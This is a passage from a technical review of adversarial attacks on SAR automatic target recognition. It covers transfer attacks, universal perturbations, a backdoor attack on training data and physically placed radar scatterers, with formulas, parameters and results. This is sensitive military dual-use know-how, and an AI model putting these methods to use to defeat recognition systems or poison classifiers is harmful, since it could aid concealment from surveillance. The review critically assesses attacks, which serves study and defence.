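Chinese researchers soon began adapting the optical methods, and speed was one of their first concerns because the Carlini and Wagner attack runs a long search for every image. Du Chuan and colleagues argued that the features a deep network extracts from SAR images are highly redundant, and replaced the search with a U-Net, an encoder-decoder network originally designed for medical images. Once trained, the U-Net produces the perturbation in a single pass. Gao and colleagues report that this was much faster and almost as effective.

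Another change was to keep the perturbation on or near the target. The background changes as a vehicle moves, so a pattern that depends on particular patches of grass would be little use. Meng Tianying and colleagues used texture to outline the vehicle and allowed changes only inside the outline. The local aggregative attack, by Du and colleagues, clusters the altered pixels near the target to roughly imitate a scattering centre. Gao and colleagues consider these restrictions an improvement, but point out that they still do not tie the perturbation closely to how a target scatters radar waves.

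Wan and colleagues, at the PLA Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou, trained a generator for their fast sparse adversarial attack. It compresses a clean 128 by 128 chip into a smaller set of features, which two branches then expand back to full size. One branch computes a candidate change for each pixel, and the other produces a map of ones and zeros that marks which pixels may change.

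The training loss is a weighted sum of three penalties. The attack penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, so it is large when the classifier is confident and correct. The other two penalize the L2 size of the change and the number of ones in the map. When Wan and colleagues removed the penalty on the map, the generator altered every pixel.

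They compared their method with four earlier sparse attacks on five networks, whose clean accuracy on MSTAR ranged from 96.17% to 98.72%. The table gives some of the results.

| Measure | Fast sparse attack | Best of the four earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Images GoogLeNet still recognised | 4.58% | 12.24% |
| Pixels changed | under 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Time per image | under 0.0025 s | 0.0971 s |
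| Structural similarity (InceptionV3) | 0.9896 | 0.9892 |

At this image size, 0.05% is about eight pixels. The five networks recognised fewer than 13% of the altered images (the abstract has "more than 13%", which looks like a slip). The gain in similarity is too small to matter, and altering so few pixels would give a high score anyway. The clear improvements are in speed and the number of pixels altered, although the times exclude training the generator.

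Wan and colleagues argue that such a small change is physically feasible because an attacker could place absorbing or strongly reflecting material around the target. Their experiment does not test this, and the attack's design makes it doubtful. The generator needs the clean image to choose which pixels to change, and it chooses them separately for each image. People placing reflectors on the ground do not have that image and cannot rearrange the reflectors every time the radar looks from a new angle. A real reflector would also spread over more than one pixel, while a smoothing filter might remove isolated dots. The attack's speed is useful mainly to someone altering image files as they arrive.

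### What access to the file assumes

In nearly all these experiments, the attacker is an intruder who needs access to both the network's weights and the image files. Someone with that access could more simply erase the vehicle from the picture, substitute an old image or change the classifier's output label. A faint perturbation is worth the trouble only if a person or another program also checks the image and would notice cruder tampering.

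Assuming access to the weights and images is reasonable for the developer of a recognition system, who already has both. The high fooling rates are good evidence that ordinary networks trained on radar images have this weakness, but poor evidence of how often an enemy could exploit it. Gao and colleagues note that white-box examples usually lose much of their effect even against another network, let alone a real radar.

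### Attacks on detectors

A detector has to locate the vehicle in a larger scene as well as classify it. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each one, while YOLO predicts positions and classes in a single pass. Both give an attacker more outputs to interfere with than a classifier does. Gao and colleagues list three aims from the optical literature: hiding a target, giving it the wrong class and disrupting the candidate boxes that mark where objects might be.

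A hidden target is a more serious problem for a surveillance system than a mislabeled one, because an analyst may never look at a place the software has not marked. Hiding a target can also be harder than changing its label, because a detector often produces several overlapping boxes for one vehicle and the attack has to suppress all of them. Researchers measure attacks on detectors by missed targets and false alarms, so the results cannot be ranked against a classifier's fooling rate.

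The optical attacks use either a pattern over the whole image or a local patch. A whole-image pattern is far less practical for radar. One square kilometre sampled every 30 centimetres contains about 11 million pixels, compared with 7,744 in each chip that A-ConvNet uses, and a physical attacker would have to control the echo from the entire area. Gao and colleagues therefore favour patches on the target and suggest exploiting the difference in energy between the target and its background. The Fudan attenuation patch takes this local approach.

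### Tampering with the training data

In a backdoor attack, the model learns during training to give the label the attacker wants whenever a trigger pattern appears in an image. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes the usual accuracy tests. Gao and colleagues distinguish poisoning, in which the attacker alters only the training data, from Trojan attacks, in which the attacker may also alter the network's weights, structure or training procedure. In some versions the poisoned images keep their correct labels, so a check for mislabelled images will not find them.

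Zeng and colleagues describe their 2026 method as the first backdoor attack on neural networks that classify SAR images. The method first creates a trigger by adding random noise to a random set of pixels. A genetic algorithm then combines and mutates candidate triggers to find ones that succeed often while changing the image as little as possible, as measured by the L2 norm. These aims conflict, so the algorithm keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on both. It also limits the difference in classification error between the backdoored model and a clean one, since a sudden drop in accuracy would make the owner suspicious.

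Zeng and colleagues tested the method on MSTAR and FUSAR-Ship with six types of network, and reported that it succeeded more often and was harder to see than five existing backdoor attacks. Finished models were already known to be vulnerable, and these experiments show that the training process is too.

The attacker no longer needs to calculate a new perturbation for each image, but he must gain access to the training process and later make the trigger appear in the image he wants the model to misclassify. If the trigger is faint pixel noise, he again has to edit the victim's file.

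## Image experiments without access to the classifier

A perturbation computed on a surrogate model usually keeps part of its effect against the unknown victim model. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) measured this transfer in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*. They ran PGD on a ResNet-18 trained on real radar images of ten vehicle types. The perturbations fooled that network on 99.63% of the images, and fooled ten other networks trained on the same images on an average of 51.87%.

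### Why a perturbation carries over

The linear classifier from the white-box example helps here too, with all its weights now equal in size. A calculated pattern moved its score by 0.61. Suppose the attacker knows only the surrogate's weights and changes each pixel in the direction that harms the surrogate. If the surrogate's weight and the victim's weight have the same sign at a fraction q of the pixels, the victim's score moves by

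(2q − 1) × 0.61

When q is 0.5, the harmful and helpful changes cancel. When q is 0.6, the score moves by about 0.12, a fifth of the white-box effect but more than 17 times the typical effect of random noise of the same strength. Two models therefore don't need to be very alike for a perturbation to transfer.

In a real network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. Researchers measure agreement by the cosine similarity of two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Peng and colleagues found a small positive similarity for most images, even when the surrogate was trained on simulated images and the victims on real ones. This is probably because networks trained for the same task rely on some of the same features. In *TAN*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) cite experiments from 2016 in which adversarial examples transferred between networks with different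 architectures and even different training sets, as long as the task was the same.

A surrogate can also overfit to speckle, the random grain that multiplies each pixel's brightness by a factor unrelated to the type of vehicle. A network with millions of weights and fewer than 3,000 training chips can come to depend on chance patterns in this grain, and part of the perturbation then goes into changing them. That part is wasted on another network, which depends on different patterns. Zheng and colleagues argue that a perturbation overfits the surrogate more easily on SAR images because they have one channel, while colour photographs have three.

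This explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Peng and colleagues added artificial speckle to the surrogate's training images and, in a separate test, blurred them with a median filter. Both changes should stop a network from relying on the exact speckle pattern, but they improved transfer only slightly.

### Randomising the speckle and combining surrogates

One remedy is to compute the gradient on several copies of the image, each with different random speckle, and average the results:

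g = (1/N) Σ ∇ₓL(f(x ⊙ nᵢ), y)

Here nᵢ is a fresh speckle pattern, ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel, and N is the number of copies. Averaging tends to cancel the parts of the gradient that depend on one particular speckle pattern, leaving the parts that depend on the vehicle. Peng Bowen's team at NUDT published a speckle-based transfer attack in 2022.

Another remedy is momentum. Plain PGD follows the latest gradient at every step, so it can get stuck on a pattern that suits only the surrogate. The momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM) keeps a running total,

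gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

and moves each pixel according to the sign of that total. The constant μ sets how much of the earlier total to keep.

An attacker can also use several surrogates at once and look for a perturbation that raises their combined loss. A weakness that only one network has contributes little to that loss, so the search tends to find weaknesses that the networks share, and the unknown victim classifier may have them too.

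Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), who also built the fast sparse attack, combine these ideas in *Black-box Attack Algorithm for SAR-ATR Deep Neural Networks Based on MI-FGSM*. They randomise the speckle, then use an optimiser that adapts the size of each step and calculates the gradient slightly ahead of the current position. A modified form of momentum mixes the current gradient with the running average to keep the direction stable.

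The team reports black-box results for an ensemble of standard recognition networks. On MSTAR, the success rate was 3% to 55% higher than for existing attacks, and on the ship images of FUSAR-Ship it was 6% to 57.5% higher. The abstract gives no absolute fooling rates. If the gains are in percentage points, a gain of 55 could mean a rise from 20% to 75% or from 40% to 95%, and a defender would see those very differently. The low end of each range is probably the better measure of progress, since it presumably comes from the comparison with the strongest earlier attack.

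### Shared features and a trained opponent

Other attacks target a network's internal features instead of its final output. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and bright spots, which different networks tend to learn in similar ways, while later layers differ more. In 2023 Lin and colleagues published an attack on these early, or shallow, features for SAR images, on the principle that disrupting them should also disrupt the later layers of any network that uses them.

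The comparison by Peng and colleagues includes a related method, BIA, which disrupts features in an intermediate layer. With a ResNet-18 surrogate trained on the victim models' own real images, BIA fooled the victims on 79.01% of images, against 51.87% for PGD. TI, which smooths the gradient over neighbouring pixels, reached 78.67%, so attacking features worked well in this test but did not appear necessary.

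The Transferable Adversarial Network, from Du Meng's group at NUDT's College of Electronic Engineering in Hefei, trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a clean chip into an adversarial example in one pass, and the attenuator slightly distorts that example to make the surrogate recognise the vehicle again. The generator's loss has three terms, which penalise it if the surrogate recognises the example, if the surrogate recognises it after the attenuator's distortion, and if the perturbation is large in L2 norm. The attenuator must also keep clean images recognisable, which prevents it from distorting them too heavily.

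A perturbation that survives a distortion meant to weaken it should depend less on the details of the surrogate. The attenuator weakened the attack considerably, raising the surrogates' average accuracy on adversarial examples from 2.68% to 28.15%. The group updated the generator three times for every update of the attenuator to keep the attenuator from becoming too strong.

The group trained six networks on MSTAR, with clean accuracies between 96.17% and 98.72%, and used each in turn as the surrogate against the other five. The table shows results averaged over the five victims, with MI-FGSM for comparison. The perturbations were similar in size.

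| Surrogate | Fooling rate, Hefei generator | Fooling rate, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 91.3% | 81.1% |
| ResNet50 | 90.1% | 80.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 84.8% | 74.0% |
| MobileNet | 84.7% | 41.2% |
| InceptionV3 | 84.5% | 66.1% |
| ShuffleNet | 80.4% | 35.5% |

The generator was the strongest attack in every pairing of surrogate and victim, though it was slightly weaker than several older methods against the surrogate itself. Its advantage was about ten points when the surrogate was DenseNet121 or ResNet50, but more than 40 with the lightweight MobileNet and ShuffleNet. Much of the gain therefore comes from making a poor surrogate usable. Once trained, the generator takes about two milliseconds per image, compared with four to 18 for MI-FGSM, depending on the network.

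### One pattern for every image

All these methods need the clean image first, but an attacker can calculate a universal perturbation in advance. In *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack*, Peng Bowen's team calculated such a perturbation on one substitute network and tested it on eight others, using 1,000 MSTAR images. The average fooling rate was 64.6% with changes limited to 16 grey levels out of 255.

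The same experiments included random noise as a control, and the results change the picture considerably.

| Victim | Universal pattern | Uniform random noise |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 81.2% | 62.9% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 74.4% | 44.4% |
| ResNet50 | 69.2% | 2.6% |
| AlexNet | 67.4% | 24.5% |
| VGG11 | 53.0% | 6.4% |
| SqueezeNet | 48.7% | 0.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 45.3% | 0% |
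| Average | 64.6% | 26.7% |

Without a noise control, a fooling rate can overstate how much an attack's calculated pattern contributes. ShuffleNetV2 was so fragile that noise fooled it almost as often as the calculated pattern did. The results for ResNet50 and A-ConvNet are more impressive because noise alone rarely fooled either, even though A-ConvNet had the lowest fooling rate of all under the attack.

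Noise alone doesn't explain all of the successful attacks. Peng and colleagues tested two universal methods on another data set, where uniform noise fooled the victim models only 0.13% of the time. With a surrogate trained on the victim models' real images, the universal patterns fooled them 47.48% and 47.99% of the time.

Success also depended on the vehicle. The pattern made each network misclassify at least 86 of the 100 images of the 2S1 howitzer, but five of the eight networks still recognised every T-72. The wrong answers were concentrated in a few labels, which included BMP-2 for all eight networks and T-72 for seven. Peng's team explains that the pattern adds features that combine with the vehicle's own to support these labels. Vehicles that already belong to one of these classes are mostly still recognised correctly. The pattern would therefore do little to hide T-72s, except from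 DenseNet121, which misclassified all 100 images of them.

The team also applied either a median filter or multiplicative noise to the altered images before classification. The filter left the average fooling rate almost unchanged at 64.2%, while the noise, which resembles speckle, reduced it to 49.3%. Noise of this kind can therefore weaken even a pattern that works on many images and networks.

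The team says the attack needs no access to the victim classifier's gradients, weights, architecture or training data. Its experiments used MSTAR and SARSIM, a set of simulated radar images whose classes include a Peugeot 607 and a Humvee. The claim about training data is most convincing if the substitute model learns from one set and the victim from the other, because the two then share neither images nor sensor.

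### Choosing the wrong label

Du Meng and colleagues reported targeted results for transfer attacks on SAR classifiers in 2023. In January 2025, Zheng and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Technology believed that theirs was the first study of such targeted attacks.

The Beijing method adapts contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for related inputs and different outputs for unrelated ones. At each step, it blends the current adversarial image with a random crop of the clean image, and also takes crops from 50 other images. An extra loss term favors perturbations that keep the surrogate's scores the same after blending but different from its scores for the other crops. The perturbation therefore has to affect the scores more than the rest of the image does.

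Zheng and colleagues computed perturbations of up to 16 grey levels on AMS-CNN, a compact network designed for SAR, and tested them on six other networks with 1,000 MSTAR images. AlexNet gave the label the attacker wanted 17.9% of the time, compared with 14.9% under the plain iterative attack. The rate is still low, since a classifier picking one of the ten labels at random would match the attacker's choice 10% of the time. Under the plain attack, the predictions clustered in BRDM-2 whatever label the attacker wanted, and the new method reduced this clustering.

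The Hefei generator did much better, with targeted success rates on other networks ranging from 47.78% to 81.04% and averaging 63.7% over the 30 pairings. But the scoring was more generous, because Du Meng and colleagues tried every class as the target for every image, including the image's true class. A tenth of the cases therefore counted as successes before any attack. If all of those remained successes, the average for the other cases was about 60%.

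The choice of surrogate may explain some of the remaining difference. With ShuffleNet as the surrogate, MI-FGSM reached only 16% to 19% in the Hefei tests, close to the Beijing figures. AMS-CNN, like ShuffleNet, is a small network. Another reason may be that the generator is trained on thousands of images, while the Beijing method optimises each perturbation separately.

Zheng and colleagues also found that randomly resizing and padding the image helped targeted transfer, but momentum and TI made almost no difference. TI had raised the untargeted rate by 27 points in the comparison by Peng and colleagues, which used another data set, so a technique that improves untargeted attacks may do little for targeted ones.

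### Warping the image

*SRAW-Attack* (2026), by researchers at Fudan, distorts the image's geometry instead of adding a pattern to it. The method lays a grid over the image and places a control point at the centre of each cell. Moving these points warps the image smoothly. To decide where each point should go, the attack uses the gradient averaged over several warped copies, with momentum added. It allows points on the vehicle to move only a little and points in the background to move further.

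The first version of the paper, from January 2026, tests five networks on MSTAR, with clean accuracies between 96.22% and 99.65%. Each network served as the surrogate for attacks on the others. These attacks reduced the victims' accuracy by 73.33% on average, to about a quarter. The average fooling rate in the white-box tests was 78.35%, so the attack was only slightly less effective against unfamiliar networks. PGD, by contrast, lost nearly half its effect in the ResNet-18 example.

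The Fudan team's explanation is that SAR classifiers rely too much on the background. The team supports this with heat maps in which the regions that most influence a network's answer lie mainly outside the vehicle. If all five networks had learned to rely on the same fields of grass, distorting the background could well mislead them all. But the attack also distorts the vehicle, so its success alone does not show which part of the distortion caused the errors. A test that warped only the background would help to settle this.

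The warp may simply damage the picture enough to confuse any classifier. The paper compares the method with six other calculated attacks but not with random warps of the same size, and the universal attack shows how much such a control can matter. The Hefei results also suggest the opposite about the background, since those perturbations transferred well while concentrating on the vehicle.

The warped images look more natural than those produced by the other methods. On VGG, their structural similarity to the originals was 0.57, the highest of the seven methods, compared with 0.46 for FGSM. Identical images would score 1, so the changes are still visible.

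### What surrogate and victim have in common

Du Meng and colleagues say that their attack needs no prior knowledge of the victim. But all six of their networks were trained on the same MSTAR images, so the surrogate and the victim shared a sensor and ten vehicle classes as well. The Beijing and Fudan experiments on MSTAR have the same overlap. The attacker in these studies lacks the victim's weights but knows which ten vehicles it can recognise and has its training images, which a foreign military would guard at least as closely as the weights.

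Different network designs make the test harder than a white-box attack, and the results show that ordinary classifiers trained on one data set share many weaknesses. But the results cannot show how well an attack would work on a classifier trained on other images. Testing that requires training the attacker's classifier and the target classifier on separate images.

### An attacker with only simulated images

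In the synthetic-to-measured study by Peng Bowen's team, the attacker trains a surrogate model on simulated radar images, without seeing the victim classifier or any real radar image. He knows his own vehicles in detail, so he can build computer models of them and simulate how they would look to the enemy's radar. The team suggests that he could get the radar's frequency, resolution and viewing geometry from intelligence and from the signals he receives.

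The study uses SAMPLE, a public dataset from the US Air Force Research Laboratory that pairs 1,345 real radar images of ten vehicles with simulated images of the same vehicles from the same angles. It trained eleven victim networks on the real images and the surrogates on the simulated ones. The two kinds of image differ enough that a ResNet-18 surrogate recognised more than 99.9% of the simulated images but only 66.47% of the real ones.

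PGD's average fooling rate fell from 51.87% to 24.97% when the surrogate was trained on simulated images instead of real ones. Rates for stronger attacks also fell, with TI dropping from 78.67% to 42.50%. Shared training images had therefore accounted for roughly half the success of a typical black-box attack.

The team then adjusted the surrogate to recover some of the loss, without using any real images. It could not measure how well the surrogate's gradients matched the victim's, so it maximised a substitute:

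½ [cos(g*(x + n), g*(x)) + cos(g*(x), g(x))]

In this formula, x is a simulated image, n is random Gaussian noise, g is the gradient of the original surrogate and g* is that of the adjusted one. The first term is meant to keep the gradient stable when the image changes a little, as it would between simulation and reality. The second keeps the adjusted surrogate close to the original, whose gradients already agreed slightly with those of the victim models. The team first retrained the surrogate for stability, then replaced its sharp on-off activation function with a smooth one and changed the weight of its shortcut connections, choosing the settings that scored best.

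The table gives the average fooling rates for PGD, with changes of up to 16 grey levels on a scale of 255.

| Surrogate | Trained on real images | Trained on simulated images | Simulated, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.87% | 24.97% | 47.36% |
| ResNet-34 | 49.57% | 17.63% | 46.10% |
| ConvNeXt | 53.35% | 39.02% | 52.72% |

The adjustment almost closes the gap for PGD, but not for the best attacks. TI on the adjusted ResNet-18 reached 56.23%, 22 points below its rate with real images. When the team limited the attack to three artificial scattering centres instead of letting it change every pixel, the adjustment raised the average rate on four victim models from 26.25% to 35.25%.

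A surrogate can recognise real vehicles accurately yet produce weak attacks. Training on noisy copies of the simulated images raised ResNet-18's accuracy on real images to 90.91% but cut its fooling rate to 17.56%. The fully adjusted surrogate classified only 46.82% of real images correctly, yet its fooling rate averaged 45.22% over five trials. Defenders therefore cannot assume that an attacker with an inaccurate surrogate will produce weak attacks.

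The study's attacker is closer to a real adversary than those in the other studies, but still has some of their advantages. For every real image, the attacker has a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. The attacker calculates the perturbation on the simulated image and adds it to the real image file, which still requires access to the victim's data. The simulation also models the correct sensor and covers exactly the ten classes the victim classifier was trained on. When the team trained surrogates and victims on different random subsets of 70% of the data, the attacks transferred less well, though the adjustment still helped.

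The tests also used images on which the attacked classifiers had been trained, and nearly all of the classifiers labeled every clean image correctly. This may have made them harder to fool than they would be in use, since a network is usually most confident about images it was trained on. Peng and colleagues propose next testing attacks in which the attacker has the wrong imaging algorithm, viewing geometry or set of vehicles.

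## Experiments limited to changes that radar scattering can produce

The test with simulated images used three artificial scattering centres from an attack that Peng Bowen's team published in 2022. Allowing only changes that fit a scattering formula excludes almost every perturbation in the earlier experiments.

### Why most pixel changes match no object

*Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024), a paper on detecting attacks, calls breaking into a radar system to alter its pixels "hardly feasible". An attacker would instead have to reproduce the adversarial pattern by placing objects on the ground, but no suitable object exists for most patterns. *Physics-Oriented Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Target Recognition* explains that a SAR image depends only on the imaging equations, so a physical attacker must work out how a new object would change those equations.

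A real object cannot change one pixel of a radar image without also changing its neighbours. With the imaging settings that Peng and colleagues use for MSTAR, a pixel covers about 17 centimetres in range and 20 centimetres across the line of sight, while the radar's range resolution is about 25 centimetres, so even a perfect point reflector brightens several pixels. FGSM often brightens one pixel and darkens the next, which is finer detail than a single reflector can produce.

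Darkening a pixel is also difficult because a reflector mostly adds energy, so an attacker would have to absorb, block or cancel the echo from that spot. Changing the speckle on grass would be harder still. Adjusting one patch by two grey levels would require controlling many small echoes to a fraction of the three-centimetre wavelength. The attacker would have to do this for thousands of patches, and the result would hold for only one viewing direction.

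Lemeire and colleagues note that an altered image can violate the physics of SAR imaging even if the perturbation's norm is limited or the image is structurally very similar to the original.

### The scattering formula

The attributed scattering centre model (ASCM) dates from the late 1990s. For one scattering centre, it gives the echo as

E(f, φ) = A · (j f/f_c)^α · exp[−j (4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)] · sinc[(2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ̄)] · exp(−2πf γ sin φ)

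Here f is the frequency, which varies during the pulse, and f_c is the centre of the band. The angle φ is the direction from which the radar looks, measured from the middle of its path. The speed of light is c, and j is the square root of −1, which allows a single number to hold both the strength and the phase of a wave. The factors have the following meanings:

- A is the strength of the echo.
- (j f/f_c)^α describes how the echo varies with frequency. The exponent α depends on the shape: 1 for a trihedral or dihedral, 0.5 for a cylinder, 0 for a sphere, and negative values for diffraction at some edges and corners.
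- The first exponential gives the phase that results from the centre's position, with x measured along the line of sight and y across it. It contains 4π instead of 2π because the wave travels out and back. At MSTAR's centre frequency of 9.6 GHz, moving the centre 1.6 centimetres further away turns the phase through a full cycle.
- The sinc factor describes a long reflector of length L that faces in the direction φ̄. The function sinc(u) is sin(u)/u, which equals 1 at zero and falls away on both sides. For a reflector one metre long, it reaches zero when the radar is only 0.9 degrees away from facing it squarely.
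- The last exponential gives a compact reflector a mild dependence on viewing angle, and γ sets how strong it is.

Compact reflectors such as trihedrals and spheres have no length in the model, so L and φ̄ are zero. For long reflectors such as dihedrals and cylinders, γ is zero. A vehicle's echo is the sum of the echoes from all its scattering centres.

To produce an image, Peng and colleagues calculate E at 85 frequencies and 85 angles and rearrange the values on a rectangular grid. They reduce the values near the edges of the grid to weaken the side-lobes, then apply an inverse Fourier transform, which converts frequencies and angles into positions. A compact reflector appears as a small blob, and a long one as a streak across the line of sight.

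### Searching over scatterers

Peng and colleagues trace the use of such a model in attacks to a 2021 paper by Dang Xunwang and colleagues. The attack in that paper reached a fooling rate of 42% against a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, with only two classes to choose between.

NUDT's scattering-model-guided attack (SMGAA) applied the idea to deep networks and all ten MSTAR classes. Its problem is

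maximise L(f(x + I(Θ)), y) over Θ

where L is now the loss again, Θ holds the ASCM parameters of the added scatterers, and I(Θ) is the image computed from them. Each scatterer has seven parameters, so three scatterers have 21, compared with the 7,744 pixels that an ordinary attack on A-ConvNet can change. Gradient methods still work, because a small change in a scatterer's position or strength produces a smooth change in the image. But the search gets stuck more easily. A bright dot may have to cross a region where it does little harm before it reaches one where it does a lot.

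Peng and colleagues start many candidates at random places on the vehicle and its shadow. They vary the step size at random and sometimes accept a step that lowers the loss. No scatterer may be brighter than the brightest point on the vehicle. The search ends when the network's confidence in the true class falls below 10% or after a set number of steps.

The table shows the fooling rates for eight networks on 1,000 MSTAR images. The last column gives PGD's result under a limit that Peng and colleagues chose to match the three scatterers.

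| Network | One scatterer | Two | Three | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 67.3% | 87.4% | 93.0% | 66.1% |
| SqueezeNet | 59.6% | 83.9% | 92.3% | 12.9% |
| A-ConvNet | 60.4% | 82.4% | 91.9% | 5.3% |
| VGG11 | 49.5% | 78.8% | 89.8% | 17.2% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 59.2% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 100.0% |
| ResNet50 | 50.2% | 73.2% | 85.3% | 29.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 43.8% | 69.0% | 81.7% | 99.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 39.5% | 62.8% | 74.8% | 100.0% |
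| Average | 53.7% | 77.1% | 87.2% | 53.8% |

Peng and colleagues matched SMGAA and PGD in a way that favours SMGAA, which looks much stronger in the averages. They measured how much the scatterers changed pixels on average, about 1.4 grey levels out of 255, and made that the most PGD could change any pixel. The scatterers could concentrate their whole effect in a few bright spots. When the same team allowed PGD four grey levels in another test, A-ConvNet's accuracy fell to 41.9%.

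MobileNetV2 resisted scatterers best but misclassified every image under PGD. A-ConvNet was barely affected by the faint PGD pattern but misclassified nine images in ten when three scatterers were added. So a network that withstands small changes all over the image may still be vulnerable to a few bright dots. When a single scatterer fooled A-ConvNet, the network gave the wrong class an average probability of 86.5%.

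When Peng and colleagues calculated three scatterers on one network and tested them on the other seven, the average fooling rate fell from 87.2% in the white-box setting to 25.7%. Scatterers calculated on VGG11 transferred best, with an average of 33.0%, and SqueezeNet was the easiest network to fool, at 35.7%. Several pixel attacks transferred better, including a sparse version of PGD at 44.3% and the team's own speckle-based attack at 38.3%. Ordinary PGD reached only 1.27%, but that figure is a poor guide to how well it transfers because its strength was tightly limited. PGD transferred far better in the team's later work, with 16 grey levels.

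At a rate of 25.7%, about one image in four still fooled a network the attacker had never seen. The published tables give no rate for scatterers placed at random, so it is unclear how much of this success was due to the calculation. Random noise accounted for a large part of the universal attack's success on some of the same networks, so a similar control would be useful here.

### What a filter removes

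Radar processing often includes smoothing to reduce speckle, so a perturbation that smoothing removes would be of little use. Peng and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the attacked images or filtering them before classification. A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and a median filter replaces it with their middle value. The table gives average fooling rates over the eight networks. The perturbation limits are matched to two scatterers, except for the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for its own minimal change.

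| Attack | No filter | Added noise | Gaussian filter | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.8% | 19.3% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| PGD | 49.1% | 42.4% | 8.9% | 5.3% |
| Sparse PGD | 76.2% | 75.5% | 33.1% | 0.2% |
| SMGAA, two scatterers | 77.1% | 77.0% | 62.6% | 56.5% |
| Speckle-based attack | 83.5% | 83.1% | 81.1% | 74.2% |

The Carlini and Wagner attack was the most successful in the table, but blurring the image made it almost useless. Blurring reduced the effect of the attack that used two scatterers by less than a fifth.

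How much of a perturbation survives a Gaussian filter depends on the perturbation's shape. A filter three pixels wide and three high, with a standard deviation of one pixel, gives the central pixel a weight of 0.20, each of the four nearest neighbours 0.12, and each corner 0.08. If a perturbation alternates between brighter and darker like a chessboard, the positive and negative parts nearly cancel and about 1% remains. A single altered pixel keeps 20% of its change in brightness, while the centre of an evenly brightened patch three pixels wide keeps all of it. Of these shapes, a scatterer's blob is closest to the patch. The median filter suppresses isolated pixels even more, because one extreme value among nine is never the middle value. This explains why sparse PGD fell from 76.2% to 0.2%.

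The size of the change also matters. Peng and colleagues ran the Carlini and Wagner attack without a margin, so the altered image was only just across the boundary between two classes, and any weakening of the change could move it back. Even the added noise, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 grey levels, reduced the fooling rate to 19.3%. SMGAA had a margin because it continued until the network's confidence in the true class fell below 10%. A Carlini and Wagner attack with a similar margin would probably have survived better, though perhaps not much better after a blur.

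The speckle-based attack did better than SMGAA under both filters, although it uses no scattering formula. As tested, it smooths the gradient over a 15 by 15 pixel window before each step, changes only the target and its shadow, and adds to the perturbation until it reaches the L2 limit. This produces a broad, smooth and fairly strong pattern that a small blur hardly alters. Ruan and colleagues group this attack with the ordinary pixel methods. Surviving a filter is therefore good evidence that a perturbation is smooth and strong enough to last through processing, but it does not show that an object could produce it.

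The paper also reports that resizing the images left SMGAA's fooling rate unchanged while reducing PGD's from 49.1% to 6.3%. This comparison means little because SMGAA already works at the smaller image size, so its perturbations did not need to be resized.

### Errors in position and strength

Anyone building a scatterer from the calculated parameters would get some of them slightly wrong. To see which errors matter, Peng and colleagues changed one property at a time in the single scatterers they had calculated for A-ConvNet and tested the images again.

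Errors in α and γ made no difference to the fooling rate because, in the formula, both parameters have little effect on the echo under MSTAR's imaging conditions. MSTAR's band extends only 3% either side of its centre, so even with α equal to 1, the strength changes by 3% from the middle of the band to its edge. The radar forms each image from viewing angles spanning less than three degrees, over which the largest γ allowed in the search changes the echo by about 5%. An attacker would therefore not need to match a material's frequency response closely.

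The scatterer's strength and position mattered more. The fooling rate dropped when a scatterer was much weaker or much stronger than calculated. It also dropped when the scatterer moved, and errors in range lowered it more than errors across the line of sight. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to long reflectors, whose streaks already extend across the line of sight and still cover much of the same area after a small shift in that direction. They describe performance as stable within relatively narrow limits and conclude that an attacker has some tolerance for error.

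The attack succeeded more often when the search could use stronger scatterers from the start. In a test on 100 images with a shorter search, one scatterer no brighter than the vehicle's brightest point fooled the networks 45.6% of the time on average. Raising the brightness limit by 0.5 decibels, or about 6% in amplitude, increased this to 69.0%, and raising it by 1.5 decibels increased it to 79.3%. Peng and colleagues explain that SAR software usually rescales an image so that its brightest point has the value 1, so a very bright scatterer dims everything else, including the vehicle. A recogniser that scales its images differently might not have this weakness.

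The type of reflector made an even larger difference. Long reflectors fooled the networks 57.5% of the time, and compact ones only about 22%. Peng and colleagues suggest that long reflectors work better because they alter more pixels. But a long reflector has to face the radar almost exactly, and SMGAA considers only orientations within about 1.5 degrees of the middle of the radar's view. Unlike compact reflectors, long ones therefore require the attacker to know where the radar will be. Later simulations of whole scenes often use the trihedral corner reflector, which is one of the less effective, compact types.

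### Keeping scatterers out of the shadow

The search also succeeded more often when it began on the vehicle or its shadow. Single scatterers that started there had a success rate of 45.6%, compared with 34.0% for those that started anywhere in the image and 20.9% for those that started in the background. Peng and colleagues also mapped where A-ConvNet was most vulnerable, which was mainly in the shadowed areas and on the sides of the vehicle. They suggest that networks learn something about a vehicle's structure from the training images and are sensitive to anything that distorts it.

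In *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) object that SMGAA can place a bright dot in a shadow. Such a dot may fool a classifier, but it is physically implausible because a reflector there receives little signal to send back. They add that the shadow moves when the radar's viewing direction changes, and that only reflectors attached to the vehicle travel with it. The researchers work at the University of Southern California and the US Army's research laboratory, which also funded the study, so military interest in these attacks extends beyond China.

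Their version uses the same scattering formula but changes the quantity that the search maximises:

L(f(x + I(Θ)), y) + (λ/N) Σ S(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of scatterers and λ sets the weight of the new term. The score S has the same high value everywhere on the vehicle and falls steeply outside its outline. A scatterer can therefore move within the outline without changing its score, but if it moves outside, its score drops and the gradient moves it back toward the vehicle.

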